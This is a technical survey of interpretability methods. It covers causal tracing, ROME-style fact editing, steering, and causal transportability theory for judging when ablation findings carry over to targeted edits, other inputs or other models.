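The best-known attempt to choose an editing site from patching results comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find where a language model recalls a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves its activations.
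2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually stops answering "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one layer and one token (a word or part of a word). The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the *tracing effect* of that activation.

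The researcher repeats the third run for every layer and token. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers seemed to account for most of the effect at this token, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token.

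### A ROME edit in three steps

To test this, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes one weight matrix W in one MLP layer. ROME treats W as a memory. The input to W is a *key* k that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a *value* that carries facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor:

1. averages the inputs to W at the subject's last token over 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle", which gives the key k₀;
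2. searches by gradient descent for a value v₀ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a";
3. changes W so that it maps k₀ to v₀ while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v₀ − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k₀)ᵀ / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

Here C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying both sides by k₀ gives W′k₀ = v₀, as required. For any other key k, the output changes by

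(v₀ − Wk₀) × (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k₀ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

Other subjects therefore receive a fraction of the change that depends on how much their keys overlap with k₀. For instance, if C is the identity matrix and k₀ = (1, 0), the key (0, 1) receives none of the change and the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60%.

On a standard test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ROME uses tracing only to choose the layer and token. Its second step searches for any value that produces the new answer, and like DAS, it could succeed through a hidden pathway. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, successfully editing one of them wouldn't show that the original fact was stored there.

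### Testing whether tracing finds the best layer

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits to that fact should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at each of nine layers, and computed a rewrite score:

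(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means the edit raised that probability as far as possible.

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6, its default layer in GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Yet tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained:

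| Predictor of the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the editor changed | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures alone could understate how useful tracing is, because eight of the nine layers average above 96%, which leaves little variation to explain apart from the poor results at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing effects never explained more than another 3.2%.

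Of the editing goals, "fact forcing" had the clearest link to tracing. It requires the edit to make the model give the right answer when the subject is noisy, which copies the conditions of causal tracing but has little practical use. The main result also held for paraphrased prompts, GPT-2 XL and a second dataset. It still held when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them, so it applies to at least one form of ablation as well as to patching.

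Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough signal from one layer could outweigh the original fact, whichever layers supplied it. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also point out that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which counts against this explanation because it suggests that where information enters should matter.

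A case study in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), by Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, fits the idea of overriding. They used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's answer for Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa among the ten most likely next words appeared at layer 39. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. The edited model computes the new answer differently from how the unedited model computed the old one, so the original computation was a poor guide to where the edit could work.

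### Newer models and other kinds of edit

The experiments of Hase and colleagues used older models with at most 6 billion parameters, all of which write text from left to right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. They traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found the largest early effects in the same place as Meng and colleagues had, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They also measured the success of edits directly, using MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared the results with tracing and two other ways of locating facts. The table gives rank correlations across layers:

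| Comparison | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing and zeroing MLP outputs | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and gradient-based attribution | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Tracing and editing success | 0.98 | 0.33 |

In Dream, ablation, patching and gradients agree almost perfectly on where a fact is located, but tracing predicts editing success poorly. Agreement among the three methods therefore does not guarantee that any of them predicts where an edit will work.

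The correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings because Park and Jo averaged over facts and compared layers, while Hase and colleagues mainly asked whether differences between individual facts predicted where to edit each one. Tracing could identify a generally good region without showing which layer is best for a particular fact. The low correlation in Dream may also matter little in practice, because edits there worked well over a wide range of layers. The best window was layers 4 to 7 in both models. Park and Jo still chose their editing layers by measuring success directly.

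Even at a good location, edits often failed when the new answer was four tokens long. They succeeded 27% of the time in LLaDA and 34% in Dream, compared with 92% and 97% for single-token answers. Left-to-right models of similar size succeeded 89% and 95% of the time with four tokens. The search for the new value had used only inputs with the whole answer blank, but the model later has to complete partly filled answers. Including partly filled answers in the search raised the four-token success rates to 73% in LLaDA and 80% in Dream at the same layer.

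Tracing a single fact can also give unstable results. Benz and colleagues rephrased prompts for GPT-2 XL and checked which layer had the largest effect. Depending on the wording, it was layer 16, 12 or 20 for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and layer 18 or 14 for the Space Needle. These are only a handful of examples, and they say firm conclusions would need a larger study. But an editor who wants a change to hold under any wording can't choose a layer from a trace whose result depends on the wording.

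For one kind of edit, patching was a misleading guide to which layer to change. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines how four language models handle facts that change over time. The study patched in activations from prompts with a time cue to find the layer where this most affected the answer. It also added a single vector, learned from training examples, at various layers. The vector corrected fewer new cases at layers where patching had more effect, with rank correlations between −0.67 and −0.98. In Mistral, adding the vector at an early layer where patching did almost nothing corrected 45% of cases, compared with 32% at the layer where patching had the most effect.

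The measurements suggest why the best layer for an intervention depends on what the intervention writes, even when the intended effect on the answer is the same. Patching supplies a different activation for each case, whereas a fixed vector has to work for all of them. In the early layers, the time cue changed the activations in nearly the same direction in every case (an average cosine similarity of about 0.95), but at the layer where patching worked best, the similarity was only about 0.45.

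### From a successful edit back to a location

When editing a component changes a behaviour as predicted, researchers take this as evidence that the component was responsible for the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had trained a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and made the model more truthful by shifting their outputs towards the average for true answers.

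Wang and Veitch first ran the usual control, applying the same kind of shift to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads did far better. But the shift and the probes come from the same activations, so a head with an inaccurate probe may do worse only because its shift is badly estimated. A fairer comparison would use the best possible edit at each location.

They approximated this with a method normally used to fine-tune a whole model. Let o be the combined output of all the heads in a layer, W the matrix that writes this output into the residual stream, and r the residual stream after the layer. The edit changes r to

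r + (a·o) Wb

The vector b determines what the edit writes, and a·o determines how strongly it acts on a given input. The procedure is:

1. Set b to zero for every head outside the chosen set, and keep it there.
2. Take pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to the same question.
3. Adjust a and b by gradient descent so that the truthful answers become more likely relative to the untruthful ones, up to a fixed margin.
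4. Let the edited model write its own answers, and score them for truthfulness and informativeness.

With no restriction on b, this amounts to aligning the model using all its heads, which Wang and Veitch treat as the best achievable result. Edits restricted to the 16 selected heads did about as well, but edits restricted to 16 random heads were often just as good, including sets for which the simple shift had done almost nothing. The success of the selected heads is therefore not strong evidence that truthfulness resides in them. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched full alignment, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

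Suppose that exactly one head encodes truthfulness and that an optimized edit to it would always succeed. Edits to random heads succeed about 5 times in 24, so a success multiplies the odds that the edited head is the right one by at most 24/5, or 4.8. If each of the 1,024 heads was equally likely beforehand, the probability for the edited head rises from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. Edits to random sets of 16 heads succeed so often that a success is hardly any evidence of where truthfulness is encoded.

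The edits may be less local than they appear. As Wang and Veitch describe the procedure, only b is restricted to the chosen heads, while the strength a·o can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer. This may help explain why a random head works so well. The experiment also covers only one behaviour in one model, but it still refutes the general rule that a successful edit identifies the place responsible for a behaviour, because the rule failed even where the evidence looked about as strong as such evidence can be.

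A successful edit proves that *some* change at this location can produce the behaviour, which may be enough for an engineer who only wants the behaviour. An auditor who plans to monitor truthfulness by watching 16 heads needs to know much more, since a change elsewhere could alter the model's truthfulness without passing through them. Wang and Veitch argue that such monitoring would require the location to be unique or at least necessary.

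### Steering methods across many models

Other edits, known as *steering*, change activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods based on interpretability findings, on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, derived from patching, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt.

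To make a *function vector*, the researcher averages each attention head's output over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The researcher then patches these averages into prompts with scrambled examples to find which heads best restore the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the top heads' average outputs, and the researcher inserts it into a prompt with no examples. A *task vector* is simpler and doesn't require selecting heads. It is a layer's whole activation, copied from a prompt with examples into one without.

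For each combination of model and task, Da Silva and colleagues compared accuracy under steering with accuracy when the prompt contained five worked examples. The table shows how many combinations reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy:

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
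| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These are best-case figures, because they use the best layer for each combination, and the second row also uses the best strength and number of heads. Function vectors are based on the assumption that a few heads carry the task, which held fairly well for some tasks, such as translation into English, but not for others. When Mistral-v0.3 7B named capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

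The third method, DoLa, builds on the *logit lens*, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. DoLa favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, assuming that factual knowledge emerges gradually. It raised accuracy on questions about common misconceptions from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B. But across ten models, accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three. Da Silva and colleagues found that in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing that layer with earlier ones did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

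Despite these two failures, the original findings may still be correct for the models in which researchers made them. But anyone who uses such a finding to edit another model is extrapolating both from one model to another and from patching to steering.

### Attribution scores for an edit that already exists

Attribution works better when it explains an edit the researcher has already made. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied how a hint from the user ("I think the author is in the wrong") affects a model's reasoning about a moral dilemma. They trained a small network to adjust the residual stream at a middle layer, separately at each token, to bring the model's next-word probabilities closer to those it would give with the hint added or removed. The trained edit closed 47.8% of the gap in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek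 model, compared with 20.4% when the edit was trained to imitate the internal activations instead. In Google's Gemma 4, training on activations could widen the gap.

Im and colleagues then used gradients to estimate how much the adjustment at each token contributed. They checked these estimates by removing adjustments one at a time and measuring the damage. Within a typical response, the rank correlation between estimated and measured contributions was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of the adjustment alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradient estimates added information in both models, but less in DeepSeek. Each correlation rests on only ten tokens, five with the largest estimates and five chosen at random. This mixture makes a high correlation easier to achieve than it would be among tokens with similar estimates.

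The scores describe the added edit, not the original model, so Im and colleagues tested the original model separately. High scores clustered on the question and on "filler" tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Patching the original model's activations at those tokens closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Across the sets of tokens they tried, patching high-scoring tokens closed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as patching the same number of random tokens. The high-scoring tokens therefore matter in the original model, but most of the hint's effect remained unexplained.

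### Where localized edits do better

The strongest defence of localization is that earlier tests located the wrong components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues distinguish two stages in recalling a fact. Certain MLP layers first look up information about the subject, and later components extract the answer and format it. Causal tracing measures effects on the final output, so it may favour the extraction stage. Editing that stage could change the answer to one kind of question while leaving the knowledge intact for another.

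Guo and colleagues therefore located the lookup stage by its effect on intermediate representations. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they first identified the components that write the answer directly, then used patching to find the MLP layers that feed them. They fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For comparison, they also edited components chosen by tracing, random components of the same total size, and the whole model.

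Edits to the lookup layers held up better when Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions. When they retrained a model edited this way on half of the altered facts, the other half returned more slowly or not at all. Editing components chosen for their effects on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model, or worked worse, which agrees with Hase and colleagues. Probes also showed that editing the lookup layers changed more of the model's internal knowledge. This is good evidence that locating a mechanism can make an edit more robust, although the method required a lot of manual analysis and the tests covered only simple facts.

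More recent evidence is mixed. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3, which processes images as well as text. Layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0 on a detailed test of whether edits generalize, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers. But they scored lower on the matching test of whether unrelated knowledge stays unchanged, at 17.4 compared with 19.8. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3 on the first test and 19.7 on the second.

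When a component is active may predict the side effects of an edit better than its apparent meaning does. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) tests this in networks designed to be easy to interpret. Edits affected other behaviour least at units that were active on few inputs and clearly inactive on the rest. An edit to a rarely active unit has few chances to interfere with anything else. Checking whether a unit's output corresponded to a recognizable word didn't help to identify good sites, and units that passed this check were, if anything, worse ones, with a rank correlation of 0.48 in the wrong direction.

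*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compares localized and ordinary fine-tuning in five model families, using people's corrections of AI agents as training data. In Qwen, for example, the localized version trained 3.3 million parameters in layers 24 to 31, which causal tests had singled out, while the ordinary version trained 15 million across all layers. The study describes the benefits of localized editing as real but limited. It also tested two rules for predicting when localization would help, one based on the depth of the layer with the largest causal effect. The researchers had written down both rules in advance, and both failed on new model families.

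## Conditions under which a finding carries over

The failures described so far are reasons a finding might not carry over to another intervention. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call such reasons "threats" and observe that researchers usually only list them. Stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over is riskier, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. In their theory of transportability, they work out these "licensing assumptions". If the assumptions are true, researchers can compute an effect in one setting from measurements made in another.

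### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's first example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. Researchers want to know the average effect in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

where the sum runs over the age groups z. The effects come from the trial and the shares from population records, so nobody has to repeat the trial in New York. Age is an *effect modifier* here, a variable whose value changes the size of a causal effect.

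The same arithmetic works for prompts. Suppose that zeroing an attention head lowers a model's margin by 0.8 on short prompts and by 0.1 on long ones. A researcher whose test prompts are 90% short reports an average effect of

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

An engineer whose users write only 20% short prompts should expect

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

Both averages are correct. A reader can calculate the 0.24 from the two separate effects and a count of the long prompts, without running another ablation, but not from the 0.73 alone.

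A *selection diagram* records the assumption behind the formula. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. An extra node, S, points to every variable whose mechanism (the rule that determines its value from its causes) might differ between the two settings. In the trial, S points to age but not to the outcome. The missing arrow to the outcome represents the assumption that people of the same age respond alike. In the prompt example, S points to prompt length but not to the margin.

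Pearl and Bareinboim also give a general test based on the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions about interventions. An effect is transportable if these rules can turn it into an expression in which S appears only in terms that involve no intervention. Experiments in the first setting then supply some of the terms, and observation of the second setting supplies the rest. If no such rewriting exists, the assumptions in the diagram don't determine the effect. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) shows how to decide whether an effect is transportable for any selection diagram. If S points to every variable, the experiment in the first setting doesn't help.

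### Choosing the wrong subgroups

The formula fails if the subgroups don't capture what changes the effect. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this by replacing age with language proficiency, which doesn't influence the treatment's effect but correlates with age. The Los Angeles average needs adjustment if proficiency differs between the cities because New Yorkers are older, but not if it differs only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier. Data on proficiency alone can't distinguish these cases.

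Prompt length could mislead in the same way. Suppose the head's effect really depends on whether the prompt contains a second name. It is 0.9 without a second name and 0 with one. In the test data, 8/9 of the short prompts and 1/9 of the long ones have no second name, which produces the effects of 0.8 and 0.1. But half of the users' long prompts have no second name. The effect on those prompts is then 0.45 on average, and the engineer's overall average is

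0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.52

This is more than twice the 0.24 that the formula gave for length.

Another mistake is to group by something that the intervention changes. In medicine, this might be a biological marker that the treatment affects and that affects the disease. The weights must then reflect how common each level of the marker is among *treated* people in the new setting. For an ablation, the equivalent mistake is to group prompts by how strongly backup heads respond in the intact model, because the ablation changes that response. Within a single pass through the network, it is safe to group by properties of the input or by activations computed before the ablated component, since the ablation can't change those.

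### The same network, a different intervention

In Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the treatment stays the same and the population changes. Moving from random ablations to a targeted intervention usually changes the treatment instead. The network's weights stay the same, so each component still computes the same function of its inputs, and no arrow runs from S to any component.

Correa and Bareinboim (2020), in *General Transportability of Soft Interventions*, extend the theory to a wider range of treatments. A *soft intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a new rule, which may involve chance or depend on other variables. They distinguish four types, each of which has an equivalent in a neural network:

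| Type | New rule for the component | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | the old rule | the intact network |
| Atomic | a constant | zero, mean or optimized-constant ablation |
| Conditional | a function of other variables | zeroing a head only on long prompts |
| Stochastic | a random draw | resampled ablation |

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a still broader class, *interventionals*, which turn a component's old mechanism into a new one. Steering is an example because it adds a vector to the output the component already computes.

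Correa and Bareinboim prove that the effect of a conditional or stochastic intervention is a weighted sum of atomic effects, and that it is transportable exactly when the atomic effects it depends on are. For a resampled ablation of one component on one input, this means

average output = Σ (chance of writing the value v) × (output when the value is v)

A study that ablates random *sets* works in the same way. Zeroing random pairs of components in the zebra network gives scores of 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The scores can't be recovered from that average, so a researcher who records every ablated set and its result knows much more than one who keeps only the average. With the full records, the researcher can also calculate the effect of any new mixture of the same sets.

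Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats each interpretability score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, a simplified model of a network may match the network well when a test swaps each internal variable with probability 0.1. The claim that it also matches well at a probability of 0.5 is separate and much more demanding.

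Researchers can sample interventions from one distribution and estimate the average result under another by weighting each result by the intervention's probability under the second distribution divided by its probability under the first. The first distribution must include every intervention that can occur under the second, and very large weights make the estimate unreliable. Asiaee limits the weights by drawing a fraction α of the interventions from wherever failures seem likely and the rest from the distribution that the claim is about. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α is one half.

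The same method could help someone who knows roughly which edits they will consider. They could draw half of their ablations at random in the usual way and half by picking eight filters at random from the 100 highest-ranked. The average over either kind of ablation would then need weights of at most 2. But there are about 186 billion ways to pick those eight filters, so this would show how a typical set behaves, not the best or worst one.

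### Predicting combinations that nobody has tried

Suppose a laboratory has switched off several genes, some alone and some in pairs, and wants to predict the effect of a new combination. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, show when this is possible. They describe a system with an *interventional factor model*, which splits the system's behaviour into factors and specifies which interventions affect each one. The model doesn't have to specify the factors' mathematical form.

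Consider three attention heads, A, B and C. Let f(a, b, c) be the output, where 1 means that the head is ablated and 0 that it is intact. Suppose A interacts with B, and B with C, but A does not interact with C. The output is then the sum of two unknown functions, g(a, b) + h(b, c), and

f(1, 1, 1) = f(1, 1, 0) + f(0, 1, 1) − f(0, 1, 0)

To see why, write out the right-hand side:

[g(1, 1) + h(1, 0)] + [g(0, 1) + h(1, 1)] − [g(0, 1) + h(1, 0)]

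Everything cancels except g(1, 1) + h(1, 1), which is the output with all three heads ablated. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues work with probability distributions, so their version uses products and ratios, but the terms cancel in the same way.

Here is a made-up set of measurements for these heads:

| Ablated | Output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 10 |
| A | 9 |
| B | 8 |
| C | 9 |
| A and B | 4 |
| B and C | 4 |

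When all three heads are ablated, adding up their single effects predicts an output of 10 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 6, while the formula predicts 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. The formula's prediction is exactly correct if the assumed structure is right, but nobody has tested it by ablating all three heads together.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that, for each factor, researchers measure every combination of the interventions that affect it, while leaving everything else intact. They can then predict the results of every other combination if the same outcomes are possible under all the interventions and the overlapping factors can be arranged in a tree. In a chain of 20 components that interact only with their neighbours, 40 measurements (the intact network, 20 single ablations and 19 neighbouring pairs) replace more than a million.

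A second theorem covers structures that don't form a tree. If all three pairs of heads interact, but there is no additional three-way interaction, the prediction uses all seven of the other combinations:

f(1, 1, 1) = f(1, 1, 0) + f(1, 0, 1) + f(0, 1, 1) − f(1, 0, 0) − f(0, 1, 0) − f(0, 0, 1) + f(0, 0, 0)

Longer formulas also accumulate more error. If each term is an average over a separate sample of prompts and all terms have the same standard error, the standard error of a seven-term prediction is about 2.6 (√7) times that of a single term. For a three-term prediction, it is about 1.7 (√3) times.

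### Where the structure comes from

The three-term formula depends on the assumption about which components interact. Suppose instead that all three heads back one another up, so that the output is 0 when all three are missing and 1 otherwise. The formula predicts 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for removing all three, but the correct output is 0.

Ablating A, C, and then both while leaving B intact wouldn't reveal that A and C interact, because the output would be 1 every time. The interaction appears only when B is missing too, and testing for it there requires ablating all three heads, which is the experiment that the formula was supposed to replace. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that independence observed under some interventions extends to others only by assumption.

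Sometimes the wiring justifies the assumption. In the zebra network, the score is 3D + E, and no other component reads E, so E can't interact with the rest. The score after zeroing A, B and E must therefore be

f({A, B, E}) = f({A, B}) + f({E}) − f(∅) = 1 + 3 − 4 = 0

which is correct. The wiring of a transformer rules out far less. Every layer reads from the residual stream, so almost any two heads can interact through something later in the network. The evidence for a factor structure then has to come from joint ablations, preferably of about as many components as the intended edit.

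Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested their approach on simulators they had fitted to two biological datasets. They trained each method on data from the unmodified system and from single interventions, then tested how well it predicted the effects of combined interventions. Methods whose assumptions matched the simulator generally did best. On one dataset, boosted trees with no structural assumptions also did surprisingly well, and gave nearly the same results as linear regression. On the other, the effects were less additive, and combinations were hard to predict without structural assumptions.

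The theorems also treat each kind of intervention as a separate category, without assuming that similar values have similar effects. Data on "intact" and "zeroed" therefore don't guarantee anything about a third value, such as writing −2 into E, or about an off-distribution activation found by an optimizer.

### Three conditions to check

Together, these results suggest three conditions for carrying an ablation finding over to a targeted intervention:

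1. *The mechanisms are unchanged.* The network has the same weights as in the study, with no fine-tuning or compression since. This rules out errors from applying one model's scores to a different model.
2. *The study measured the effect modifiers.* It reports separate effects for the kinds of input on which the effect differs, and the user knows how common each kind will be. This rules out errors like expecting 0.73 and getting 0.24.
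3. *There is overlap or a justified factor structure.* Either the fitting distribution had a realistic chance of producing the intended combination of components and replacement values, or there are good reasons to believe a particular factor structure and the study measured every combination within each factor. This rules out missing a backup group or being surprised by a new replacement value.

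If all three conditions hold, the user finds the effect for each kind of input, either directly or with a factor formula, and then predicts the overall effect by averaging them, weighted by the new proportions. The factor structure has to hold for each kind of input separately, because two heads may compensate for each other on some prompts and not on others.

The individual steps rest on proven results. Pearl and Bareinboim derive the transport formula from a selection diagram, Correa and Bareinboim reduce soft interventions to atomic ones, Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues show which unseen combinations a factor model determines, and Asiaee proves that reweighting is unbiased when there is overlap. The list applies these theorems by treating a network's components as variables in a causal diagram and the replacement values as settings of an intervention. It uses sums where the factor theorems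 use products. None of the theorems shows that a given network meets the conditions.

The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. When one isn't met, the prediction is no longer guaranteed but may still be right. The edit that made ResNet-50 forget fences, for example, worked without meeting the third condition.

The first condition is easy to check, since anyone with both sets of weights can compare them. The second is harder, because there could always be a modifier that nobody thought of. It is still easier to check in networks than in patients, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an ablation and measure the effect on that prompt exactly, while a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If the replacement value is fixed, any variation in the effect within a subgroup must come from differences between the prompts. A wide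 spread among short prompts would therefore suggest that something besides length also changes the effect.

### Saying what the claim is about

Nobody can check these conditions if a finding doesn't specify what it measured. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every interpretability claim should state three things:

- the *estimand*, meaning the exact quantity that would answer the question;
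- the *intervention class*, meaning the manipulations that the claim covers;
- the *equivalence class*, meaning the set of explanations that the evidence can't tell apart.

Two networks can respond identically to every ablation in a fitting distribution and still differ in ways that only a different intervention would reveal. Similarly, a magnetized iron filing can look and weigh the same as an unmagnetized one, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

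The made-up finding "Head A matters little for choosing names" sounds as if it covers any situation. The same result could be reported as "Zeroing head A alone in the intact model lowers the margin by 0.02 on average, over 1,000 prompts from one template." This is longer, but readers can see that it doesn't cover joint ablations, other replacement values or other kinds of prompt.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the methods justified. In a typical case, a paper used a word like "encodes" to describe a patching result. The figure depends on how they interpreted such words. They call the gaps between claim and method potential, and attribute them more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

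They also attribute failures of model editing to transportability assumptions that nobody examined. This is plausible, but they haven't shown that examining the assumptions would have helped. Their open research questions include whether transportability criteria can predict, before an edit is made, which prompts it will work on.

Some researchers take a more pragmatic view and judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen test tasks, even if no one has identified the true internal structure. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They point to edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and to probes that fail on unfamiliar data. These failures are a good reason to want more than test results, but they don't make the full programme practical, because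 proving that the evidence singles out one explanation may be very hard for a large model. Stating the estimand and the intervention class takes only a sentence or two, and is worth doing even if that proof never becomes possible.

### When the inputs change

A finding may need to hold when the intervention, input or model changes, and evidence about one kind of change may not apply to the others. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied changes of input in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether knowing a model's mechanism on ordinary prompts helps predict when the model will answer unusual prompts correctly.

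Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, begins by using DAS to find where the model stores a variable that it needs for the task. In the task with John and Mary, for instance, this could be whether the repeated name came first or second. For each new prompt, the researcher then:

1. runs the model on the prompt and saves the stored value;
2. copies this value into runs on other prompts, which the model is known to answer correctly;
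3. checks how often the output changes in the way that the copied value should make it change.

If this usually works, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and ten kinds of change, such as typos, distracting text and other languages. Counterfactual simulation made the best predictions for eight of the ten, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

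Judging whether a price falls within a range is a task that shows why the mechanism matters. On ordinary prompts, a probe trained on last-token activations had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the currency format changed, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Many internal features predicted correctness on ordinary prompts, but few still did on altered ones, and those few were the ones that affected the model's answers.

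Huang and colleagues found less benefit where they understood the mechanism less well. On ordinary questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the model's own confidence predicted correctness slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.810 compared with 0.785). They suggest that the known mechanism was only a small part of what the model did, because the subjects share little beyond the multiple-choice format. Some representations in early layers also had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

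These results concern whether answers are correct, not how large an ablation's effect is, but they do suggest a way to look for effect modifiers. If a mechanism isn't working on some type of prompt, ablating it there may have a very different effect from the one in the study. Counterfactual simulation can test each prompt for this separately, so no one has to guess in advance which property of the prompt matters.

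### When the model changes

Findings are hardest to carry over to another model. Even if two networks have the same architecture and training data, different random starting weights lead to different final weights. In a selection diagram, S would then point to every component, so nothing would carry over under the theory. Generalizing a finding therefore requires evidence that the models resemble each other in some respect.

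Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components in different models may match: they may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. Trott tested two of these, timing and position, on attention heads that attend mainly to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points.

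Heads of this kind emerged at about the same time in models of every size, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' positions varied much more. Among the smallest models, the strongest such head was in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Even within a layer, the numbering of the heads is arbitrary.

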